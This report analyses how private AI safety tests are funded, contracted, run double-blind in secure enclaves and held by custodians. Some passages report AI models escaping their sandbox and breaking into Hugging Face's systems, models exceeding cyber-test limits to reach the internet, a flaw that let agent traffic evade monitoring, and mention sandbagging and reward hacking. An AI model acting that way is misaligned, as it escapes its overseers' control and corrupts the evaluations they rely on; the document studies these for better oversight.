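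Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematics problems. Any party can buy access, and the income helps cover the cost, which is mostly payments to mathematicians. Epoch is the sole owner. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. Equal access is an improvement on the original FrontierMath contract, but Epoch still has a strong reason to keep OpenAI happy while it is the only customer.

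Prizes attract question writers whom the organisers might never have found. Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* describes how the exam's organisers let anyone submit a question. Epoch AI notes that contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the set, before the cost of reviewing them.

Only questions that leading models got wrong went forward to human review. This is a sensible way to find hard questions, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because models appear to fail those too. Later corrections to the exam's physics questions showed that two rounds of expert review had missed some of these mistakes. A safety prize could instead pay only for items that a second expert has solved independently. Open contests are still a poor fit for hazardous subjects, because they encourage strangers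 to write down dangerous ideas and send them in.

### The same items can sell as training data

Developers train models by giving them tasks and automatically scoring the attempts, so a good test task, with its scoring program, is often also a good training task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business, who gave typical prices of $200 to $2,000 a task. An employee of one seller estimated that requests for training material outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell training environments, which are simulated websites and software used to train models.

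At $1,000 a task, one sale of the 400-task set would recover its cost. Two sellers told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much, so an exclusive sale would bring in $1.6 million to $2 million at that price, and still $320,000 to $400,000 at $200 a task. Selling test results to the five developers could earn at most $600,000.

A test set fetches its highest price as training data while it is still valuable as a test, so the owner can't wait until it is obsolete and then sell it for that price. A model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, and one interviewee suggested discarding tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Tasks of medium difficulty are also among the best for telling models apart in a test.

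These prices are mostly for programming and office work. Multiple-choice questions on virology might sell for much less, and a maker that sold its test would damage its reputation as an evaluator. But reputation matters little to a maker that is closing down, or to creditors who take over its assets. A sale could make the test's scores unreliable, and training on hazardous tasks with expert answers could also give a model the ability that the test was supposed to detect.

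### Terms for sponsors

A no-training clause should bind the owner as well as its customers, because either could use the test as training data. The clause should be in writing, unlike OpenAI's verbal promise about FrontierMath. It can also forbid other uses, such as choosing between experimental models, paraphrasing the items or passing them to a data supplier, and it should require any later owner to accept the same terms.

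The parties can agree in advance on the damages for a breach. Damages equal to the cost of replacing an item, $1,000 in the example, may not deter a developer that would pay $2,000 for a training task. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above the holder's likely loss, but that loss can include cancelled testing contracts as well as the cost of new items.

Sponsors often want exclusivity, and prices in the training market suggest how much they will pay for it. A maker that refuses would need four or five ordinary buyers to earn the same amount, and there may not be that many. One compromise is to make the sponsor the only testing customer for six months, then require the maker to offer the same service to everyone. During this period the sponsor should get scores rather than a copy of the items, because access to the items could permanently spoil the test.

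A reversion clause returns rights to the maker if the sponsor neglects the test, spends a year refusing reasonable requests to use it, or comes under a developer's control. The maker needs to keep a complete copy of the test, or it may regain the rights to questions it no longer has. Reversion works well when a sponsor abandons a test, but it doesn't remedy a leak, because the sponsor's staff still know the answers they have read.

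### Terms for the people who write the items

Epoch now promises to tell contributors about sponsors and data access. Contributors also need to know who will own their work and whether the owner may sell it for training. Agreeing to help test models for dangerous abilities does not mean agreeing to help teach models those abilities. A contract can require the owner to get the contributor's permission before selling the work for training, and to share the proceeds. Without those terms, a contributor who earned $500 for a task might later find that the owner had sold it for $4,000.

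The writers could also sell their tasks a second time to data companies, which hire the same kinds of experts. The contract should forbid them to resell a task or a close variant while the task is in use, but banning all work in their field would drive away the experts the evaluation's maker needs most.

Secret work is harder to credit, because writers can't show the questions to a future employer. The test's maker can list them as coauthors on a paper about its design without revealing who wrote which item. Some writers of hazardous questions will want no public credit, since an attacker could use a published list of names to choose whom to approach. The maker can instead give them a private letter confirming their work.

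## Can a private test be run on a private model without revealing either?

A contract can forbid a developer to train on test items, but an ordinary test still sends every question to the developer's server. Since 2024 a few evaluators and developers have instead tried putting the test and the model together in a protected computer that neither side can look into, and taking out only the results. In 2026 two evaluators tested a commercial Google model this way, although they still had to trust Google on some points.

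### What each side has to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let Pₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Rₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let Pₑ and Rₘ be the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. The two have a mutual privacy problem if

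Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

where ∩ means the overlap between two sets and ∅ is the empty set. In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

The owner's main secret is the model's weights, which a rival or a thief could use directly. The owner may also want to hide the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), its training methods and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators can have good reasons to ask for some of this. A version without safeguards shows the most the model can do, and the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word let an evaluator get a precise score from fewer runs.

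The evaluator wants to hide the test items and sometimes the scoring method. For example, if the maker of a filter for harmful prompts knows that the score will count only how many harmful prompts the filter catches, it can raise the score by blocking more of everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the US emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and reduced the pollution controls at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect the test, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

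A developer needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting whatever it learns about the model. The developer can check this most easily by watching everything the evaluator does, but that reveals the test questions, which the developer rarely needs to read.

Usually, the developer can watch the test being run, and the evaluator has only the developer's promise not to keep records. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify such a promise. They cite ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose makers created a "semi-private" set for commercial models because they thought sending questions to company servers might leak them. OpenAI's o3 was tested on that set rather than the fully private one.

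Recent events support the doubt. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security company Dragos reported in November 2026 that several companies that run AI models for customers had failed to keep data private, including data sent under "zero data retention" terms. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such companies, then stopped listing 125 of their connections as eligible for those terms.

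### A go-between or a sealed machine

*TRUCE* (2024), an earlier proposal for private testing, describes two solutions. One is a trusted third party that receives the model and the test, runs the evaluation, and sees everything. The other is a machine that hides the model and the test even from its operators.

NIST, the US standards agency, has a programme that tests models on blind data and comes close to being an intermediary. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the programme's first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test model safety.

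A go-between needs no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect developers may resist giving up control, and someone would have to make sure the go-between was unbiased. It would also hold both sides' secrets, so one break-in could expose them all.

### How a secure enclave works

Encryption normally protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network. A computer has to decrypt the data to use them, and whoever runs the computer can then read them. A secure enclave prevents this with hardware that keeps the contents of memory encrypted while a program is using them. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) uses the industry's name for this technique, confidential computing.

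Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. A data-centre technician who removed the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

Users rely on attestation, a signed proof of which software the enclave has loaded, because encryption alone doesn't tell them what program is running there. *Double Blind Evals* explains how attestation works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a real chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the basic start-up code to the final application, is hashed by the layer before it, which then hands over control. The chip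 signs the whole set of hashes.

The user sends data only if all the hashes match the ones they expect. The user's request includes a new random number that must appear in the signed report, so the operator can't reuse an old report from when the machine was running the expected software. The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just created, and no other machine can read data encrypted with that key.

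A matching hash is of little use unless the user knows which software produced it. Ideally, the software has a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Users can then check the hash themselves or ask an auditor to do it, and one honest checker is enough to expose a substituted program.

*Double Blind Evals* argues that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break these protections. That is true only if the hardware and software are sound. If the approved software allows remote logins, an administrator could change it after the chip has signed the hashes. If someone steals the chip's secret numbers, they can forge its signature. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that researchers have found weaknesses in earlier enclaves, including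 side channels, which let an attacker work out a secret from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

Medicine has a similar problem, because hospitals can't freely share patient records and companies don't want to share their models. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that MLCommons now uses confidential computing to test medical AI on patient data.

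### Protecting two parties from each other

Cloud companies sell enclaves to protect a customer from the cloud company. A double-blind test also has to protect the evaluator and the developer from each other.

A standard puzzle shows how this could work. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares the two balances, announces who is richer, and then deletes the balances. Each millionaire checks that an enclave is running this program and nothing else, then sends in their balance.

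Testing an AI model is harder because the programs can be secret too. The developer's code for running the model may reveal the model's design, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the answers are marked. But if each side hides its code, neither can be sure that the other's code doesn't copy secrets out of the enclave.

*Double Blind Evals* proposes a partial solution. Even a secret program consists largely of well-known basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. Each side can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, without knowing what the code does.

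### The procedure step by step

The full procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the items and the evaluation code.
2. One of them rents an enclave and launches it with the agreed software. This party pays, and it can switch the enclave off, but it gets no other special powers.
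3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can supply a mock version of its secret material, such as a fake model or invented questions in the right format. The other side uses it to write and debug its code.
5. Each side uploads its real material and code over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
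7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code. It then shuts down.

The sixth step gives the developer much of the assurance it needs. The developer can see, for example, that the evaluator's program sends prompts and collects replies but doesn't copy the weights. The choice in the seventh step also helps, because if only the evaluator gets the results, the developer can't use repeated scores to work out the answers, at least until somebody publishes those scores.

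A developer that holds the off switch could stop a run, but it can't see the replies, so it wouldn't know whether the run was going badly.

### The rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic tried an earlier version of this in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of UK AISI's secret questions.

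The people involved met on a call to write, review and approve the evaluation. Trask and colleagues report that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest reaching agreement, even though none of the material was secret.

The rehearsal hid less than a real test would have to. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code, though not the dataset (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). Beers and Toner nevertheless concluded that the basic research problems were solved and that larger models would mainly require engineering. Later events partly support that conclusion. The method did work on a secret model, but this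 took nearly two years to achieve, and the model still had to fit on one processor.

### The Gemini pilots in 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests of a commercial model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive member of the Gemini family.

The first evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the run and decrypted the replies afterwards, and its staff judged the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

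| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Test items | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and from Singapore's institute |
| Evaluator | UK AISI | AVERI and Singapore's institute |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| AI processor | NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA H100 |
| Main gap in secrecy or checking | The evaluator could see the model's architecture | The evaluator could not check all of Google's code |

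OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that evaluators of Google's models had previously depended on contracts and no-logging rules.

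None of these accounts gives a safety score. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, for the findings, but it doesn't include the number of prompts the evaluators used or how often the model gave a harmful reply. The pilots are evidence that two organisations can protect their secrets from each other, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether Gemini is safe. Staff from all the participating organisations co-wrote the technical report, so it isn't an independent assessment of the method either.

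In a more informative experiment, an evaluator could run AILuminate's public practice prompts and its secret ones in an enclave and compare how often the model gives a harmful reply to each set. If the two sets were equally difficult, the difference would help show how much publishing prompts makes a model look safer than it is.

### Where the evaluators still had to trust Google

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges several weaknesses. The most serious is that Google ran the model partly with proprietary code that AVERI couldn't inspect and the approved list didn't cover. Rewriting that code with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering for this project, and AVERI knowingly accepted the problem. Google's model server used a type of connection that links programs on the same machine and gives the server no direct route to the internet, but this is weaker evidence than inspecting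 the code.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for enclaves depends on the cloud company having no strong reason to cheat the user, but in the pilots Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. In principle, a dishonest Google could have approved an enclave running different software. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and services from Microsoft and NVIDIA did the checking.

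The third weakness is that nobody outside Google can confirm that the enclave runs the published operating system code. The source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But the builds use Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce one exactly.

The arrangement still clearly protected the prompts better than an ordinary API, which can record them by accident. Reading them inside this enclave would probably have required a deliberate, well-hidden effort. That may be enough protection for refusal prompts that MLCommons can replace. A government with a test of classified weapons knowledge would have good reason to ask for a neutral cloud and independent attestation.

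### Larger models and other kinds of test

The pilots used a single H100 processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 H100s just to hold the weights. The links between the processors would also have to be encrypted. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model's design, and list this as a problem for further research.

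Speed is less of a worry. *Double Blind Evals* puts the slowdown at under 5%, but it cites NVIDIA for that figure and reports no measurement from the pilots.

It identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Changing the software changes the hashes, so a developer that often updates its code may face repeated reviews. The long-term aim is something like the padlock symbol in a web browser, which lets users see that a connection is secure without studying the certificates. Until then, double-blind testing suits a planned evaluation before a major release better than a quick check of every update.

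Some tests are also hard to run inside a sealed machine. An agent that has to search the live internet needs an outside connection, and its searches could reveal the task. Evaluators could give it stored copies of the web pages it needs, but the test would be less realistic. In other cases the enclave could allow more than an API does. Although the 2026 pilots did not attempt it, a program that both sides had approved could examine the model's internal calculations while the weights stayed hidden. An evaluator might then be able to look for signs that the model was deliberately failing.

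*Double Blind Evals* also speculates that enclaves could help test highly capable models, because a model that tampered with its test environment would change the hash and the machine would stop. But the procedure it describes takes hashes when the software loads, so catching a model that changes something later would require further checks during the run.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting FAR.AI co-hosted, lists zero-knowledge proofs and formal verification among the other methods researchers are studying for verifying claims about AI systems. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, and formal verification proves mathematically that software behaves as specified. Enclaves are further along for tests that must stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing proposals for auditing models with zero-knowledge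 proofs protected the developer's secrets but let the developer see the whole audit.

### What changes for the holder of a test

A model can now take the test without its developer receiving the items, so secret items last longer. The earlier example of a holder that spends $150,000 a year replacing 150 questions assumed that using questions exposes them, and this assumption accounted for much of the cost. If no developer sees the questions, the holder can reuse more of them and spend the money on correcting mistakes and covering new dangers instead. It would still have to replace some, since developers can learn from published scores and evaluators' staff can leak questions.

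Keeping a test secret for longer could also make it more profitable. Beers and Toner suggest that private auditors could treat their prompts as intellectual property. Using an enclave would also help a holder show that it took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. But the technology works the same way whoever owns the test. AVERI ran prompts that came from MLCommons, and an enclave would have protected them equally well if a government or one of Google's competitors had owned them.

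An enclave doesn't check the quality of the test items. If the answer key is wrong, the score will be too, and the developer will be less able to notice. With an ordinary API, a developer that disputes a result can look up the question and the reply. In the Gemini pilots, Google could see neither, so it relied on the evaluators to explain what had gone wrong and describe any dangerous reply in enough detail for it to fix the model. A confidential outside audit could settle such disputes.

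Attestation also doesn't make an evaluator impartial. It can prove that the approved program ran, but AVERI's staff judged the replies after they had left the enclave, so a biased judge could still have favoured or punished the model. AVERI may also not want to do this work permanently. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an unusually action-oriented think tank that hopes to get auditing started, rather than as a standing auditor.

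Secrecy can also make a test worse. After an outside group tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but suggest giving evaluators more information about the model instead of giving developers the test. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but independence seems worth that when the developer wants a good score.

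The evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use. Meta obtained Llama 4 Maverick's Chatbot Arena rating with a version that differed from the public one, and an enclave would not have prevented that. The enclave could record a hash of the weights, but somebody would still have to confirm that the public service was running the same file. Beers and Toner mention checks against swapping models as a possible future addition to OpenMined's software.

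A developer can also refuse to take part. In the deployments that Beers and Toner examined, the system's owner could reject any question researchers wanted to ask. They argue that secrecy is no longer a conclusive reason to keep researchers out once enclaves can protect a company's secrets, and that legislation could require companies to accept important studies. Bucknall and colleagues caution that a badly designed requirement could reverse the present imbalance and force developers to expose their models to evaluators with poor security.

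## Which body should hold the withheld data?

An enclave can hide test items from a developer during a run. Between runs, someone still has to store the items, decide who may use them, and respond when a developer disputes its score. Developers, commercial evaluators, non-profit evaluators, government institutes and industry consortia all hold withheld tests already. An independent trustee could also hold them, but this has only been proposed so far.

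### What a custodian needs

In January 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues considered the related question of who should develop evaluations. Their nine criteria cover expertise in the danger and in the testing method, classified information, urgency, incentives to prevent harm, access to models, cost, and how easily a public body could verify the finished test. They first ask which bodies could build a given test, and then which of those would be quick and independent enough.

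The right body can differ even between two tests of the same danger. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a government institute build it. A test of whether a model helps people use unclassified biology requires neither, so they suggest funding several outside groups, and perhaps requiring developers to build some tests too. They warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological risk doesn't require one.

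Keeping a test takes less subject expertise than building one, and speed matters less. A custodian can store virology questions without employing a virologist, though it needs to be able to consult one when somebody disputes an answer. It has to last for as long as the data must stay secret, so it needs stable funding, and someone must be able to inspect its work and replace it if it does badly. It also needs independence, good security and access to the models being tested.

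Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a useful question about any body whose interests differ from the public's. If its test didn't work, would a public body notice, and how soon? About 18 months passed between FrontierMath's launch and the announcement that a third of its problems might be faulty, even though Epoch had good reason to want the test to be right.

### Developers

Developers have more expertise, money and access to models than anyone else. They can test a model halfway through training, with its safeguards off, as often as they like, and they never have to send hazardous questions outside the company. But a developer that holds the data can also train its models on the test questions or drop a test that gives embarrassing results, and outsiders would probably never know.

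Letting outsiders inspect a company's tests is a partial answer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, in which the research group's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task intended. The public should learn something about tests it can't see, but OpenAI will still choose which tests to keep and can change them after the staff leave.

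Developer custody is therefore fine for tests that guide a company's own research, but it is a poor arrangement for tests that other people rely on to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Evaluators inside the company

The Transluce project is part of a wider change. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'.

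*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials by METR, a non-profit evaluator. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found multiple flaws. In one, changing a single software setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which was then much less likely to be checked. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

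OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the first participants. Apollo will have the largest known presence, with six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Critics say this falls well short of the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

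Embedding evaluators at a developer can expose their secret test items. To protect developers, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators use company-managed devices, and that the company log and supervise their activity and screen whatever they take away. These are sensible ways to protect a developer's secrets, but an evaluator who types a secret prompt into a company laptop has in effect given it to the company. Embedded evaluators should therefore write new items on site or bring ones they are prepared to lose, and leave the main collection with a custodian elsewhere.

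Embedding could also help that custodian check whether a developer had kept a promise not to train on a test. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo relevant training data, and an evaluator with such access could do the check without receiving the questions. The custodian could send a hash of every 15-word run in the test, and the evaluator could hash every 15-word run in the training data and look for matches. The developer would learn only which of its existing documents matched. The search would miss reworded copies, and the evaluator would have to trust that the developer had shown it all the data.

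OpenAI published principles for outside assessment in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and could request redactions. Time to fix a security hole is reasonable. On a refusal test, however, a developer that receives the failed prompts will probably train on them, after which they no longer work as a test. The custodian should decide how many to share. If a model fails on 60 prompts, a description of the weakness and ten examples may be enough for a real fix, and the custodian can use the other 50 to check whether it worked.

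Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. OpenAI uses "safety claim" to mean a specific assertion that evidence can test, such as that training did not reward a model for deceiving people. An evaluator working this way needs fewer stored test items because it can design each test to fit the claim. But a developer that writes the claims also decides what to leave out, and a standing test held by another body can cover dangers that the claims omit.

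The new arrangements also show how to divide control over publication. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

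More than 100 researchers and others asked for stronger terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Redactions would be time-limited and allowed only to protect specific interests such as security and privacy. A custodian of secret tests needs much the same protections, because a developer that can't change a score may still try to punish whoever produced it.

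### Commercial and non-profit evaluators

Companies that sell evaluations can hire experts quickly and pay for security out of their fees. Their income is steady as long as customers are satisfied, which also puts their independence in doubt. The signatories of the open letter would not accept evaluators that have other significant business with developers, which would rule out Scale AI.

A developer can also buy a commercial custodian. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A developer that bought a company holding secret tests would get the test items without having to breach its security. A reversion clause would take effect too late, so the custody contract should require the company to transfer the items to someone else and delete its copies before any such sale closes.

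Conflict-of-interest rules can help with smaller conflicts. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of evaluations of that company, and refuses work that would misrepresent its findings. But recusal can't help if the whole organisation depends on one customer.

Non-profit evaluators can't be bought as easily as companies, and rival developers seem willing to trust them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. They would probably not give that to a firm that one of them partly owned. Non-profits can also supply specialist knowledge. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

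Security is a concern with any small evaluator. OpenAI has reported that during cyber tests at two outside partners, its models went beyond the tests' intended limits and reached the public internet. A model that can do this could also leak the test questions. Small organisations can reduce the risk by renting secure facilities or storing the most hazardous items with a government.

The more serious objection to a non-profit custodian is that it answers mainly to its funders and its own board. If it loses its grants, or its director makes a bad decision about access, developers and the public have no obvious way to intervene. Funders could make their grants conditional on a yearly outside audit and a named successor to take over the items if the organisation closed. That would give outsiders some control, although funders would still be choosing on the public's behalf.

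### Government institutes

NIST's face recognition tests are an example of government custody. Developers send NIST their software, and the agency runs it on its own computers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared 189 algorithms from 99 developers using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white. NIST published the results for each named developer but kept the photographs private.

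The photographs in NIST's face recognition tests came from government records such as visa applications and police mugshots, which no company could have collected. NIST doesn't sell face recognition software or depend on fees from the companies it tests. It has a public budget and has existed since 1901, so it does well on both independence and stability.

AI safety tests would be harder to run than NIST's. Leading AI developers don't readily hand over their models, so a government would need an enclave, an ordinary API or legal powers to test them. Experts also have to write the questions for a safety test and keep replacing them, whereas NIST's photographs already existed.

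UK AISI is closer to what a safety custodian would have to be. It lists several occasions for testing a model, including when the model exceeds the previous best on general tests, when its developer adds tools or fine-tuning after release, and when outside advances let users get more out of it. A custodian has to make items available at short notice for all of these, sometimes for a model it has already tested. National institutes can also use classified information, and they have some influence over developers. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits concrete improvements in its systems to its work with the British and American institutes, although a developer has an interest in presenting such partnerships well.

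Political pressure is the best reason to hesitate before giving the data to a government body. In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of advanced models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not know which companies were covered, who the evaluators were, what criteria they used or what they found. People could suspect that an approved company had political friends, or that a company was being punished. On the second possibility, Cato mentions the export controls that the administration placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Officials who control a secret test can also quietly decide not to run it.

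Cato accepts that some details should stay classified, but argues for narrow restrictions rather than a wholly secret process. NIST's face recognition tests show this is possible. A law could require the institute to publish its criteria, the list of models tested and the scores by a fixed date, while letting it withhold the test items. In the United States, the law should also exempt items still in use from freedom of information requests. A government could still cut the institute's budget, which is a reason to keep some tests elsewhere.

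Governments may not trust each other's institutes either. A Chinese developer has little reason to submit its best model to an American agency, and other countries might doubt that agency's verdict on an American company. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could run critical tests on behalf of institutes elsewhere. This would work among close allies. Other governments could agree on a public test design and each write their own secret items for it, as Singapore's institute did for the content it cared about in the Gemini pilot. If two institutes gave the same model very different scores, at least one of the tests would need checking.

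Existing rules call for outside evaluation but don't specify who should keep the test items. As *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The paper also points out that the code's standard for access, "appropriate", is vague.

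Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also includes NIST, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

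A regulator that can block a release shouldn't depend on a test that the applicant owns or can read. These proposals therefore favour government custody, or at least a government right to use tests that others hold. Government evaluators working inside a company would risk exposing their test items to it, just as private evaluators would, so they too would need to keep their best items outside the company.

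### Industry consortia

MLCommons holds a reserve set of prompts in addition to the practice and official prompts in AILuminate. AVERI's Gemini pilot used prompts from this reserve, and MLCommons can also use the reserve instead of the official prompts if those leak.

The consortium has enough members that it doesn't depend on any one company's money. It can draw on its members' engineers and has a good chance of getting access to their models. But companies with votes and sponsorships help govern a test of their own products.

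Competition between members protects much better against favouritism than against leniency. Google would object to a rule that favoured Microsoft, and Microsoft would object to one that favoured Google, but all members gain if the test is easy.

According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), most grades compare a model with a set of reference models. A "Good" model gives between half and one and a half times as many bad replies as the reference, and a "Poor" one gives more than three times as many. Choosing weaker reference models would therefore raise everyone's grade without changing any prompt. Nothing suggests that MLCommons has done this, but members with an interest in the grades should not choose the reference models or set the pass marks. They could still help choose the subjects and fund the work.

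Who can join the consortium also matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of leading developers, says outside assessments may help confirm its members' safety claims "in appropriate contexts". A consortium of only developers might let each one decide which contexts are appropriate. MLCommons gives academics a vote, but it would be a better custodian if public bodies had one too.

### An independent trustee

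A trustee would hold test items under written instructions from their makers. It would not build models or sell evaluations, so it would have little reason to favour any score. It could serve many small groups that can write good questions but can't afford strong security.

No such trustee exists for AI safety tests, but other industries use parts of the idea. Software companies deposit source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to customers if the company collapses. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe how experts in US patent cases may inspect a company's source code on a secured computer, with every inspection logged and no copies removed.

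Putting many organisations' tests in one place would make it an attractive target for thieves. To reduce this risk, the trustee could store only encrypted test items and split the key into three shares, any two of which could rebuild it. The maker, the trustee and an auditor would each keep one share. A thief who broke into the trustee's computers would get only the encrypted file and one share, which couldn't decrypt it alone. If the maker went out of business, the trustee and the auditor could still open the test. An enclave would combine two shares when an evaluator needed to run the test.

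Paying for a trustee is harder. Fees from developers would weaken its independence, and governments and foundations can stop funding it. An endowment would be steadier. At a 3% return, $5 million would produce $150,000 a year, enough for the 150 annual replacements in the earlier example. Someone would also need the power to dismiss the trustee's directors to keep it accountable.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a community hold the data instead, through a system called PeerBench that gives models sealed, supervised tests. The bank of test items is renewed continuously, and outsiders can see items after a delay. The researchers have built a prototype. Such a scheme has no single owner that a developer could buy or a government could pressure.

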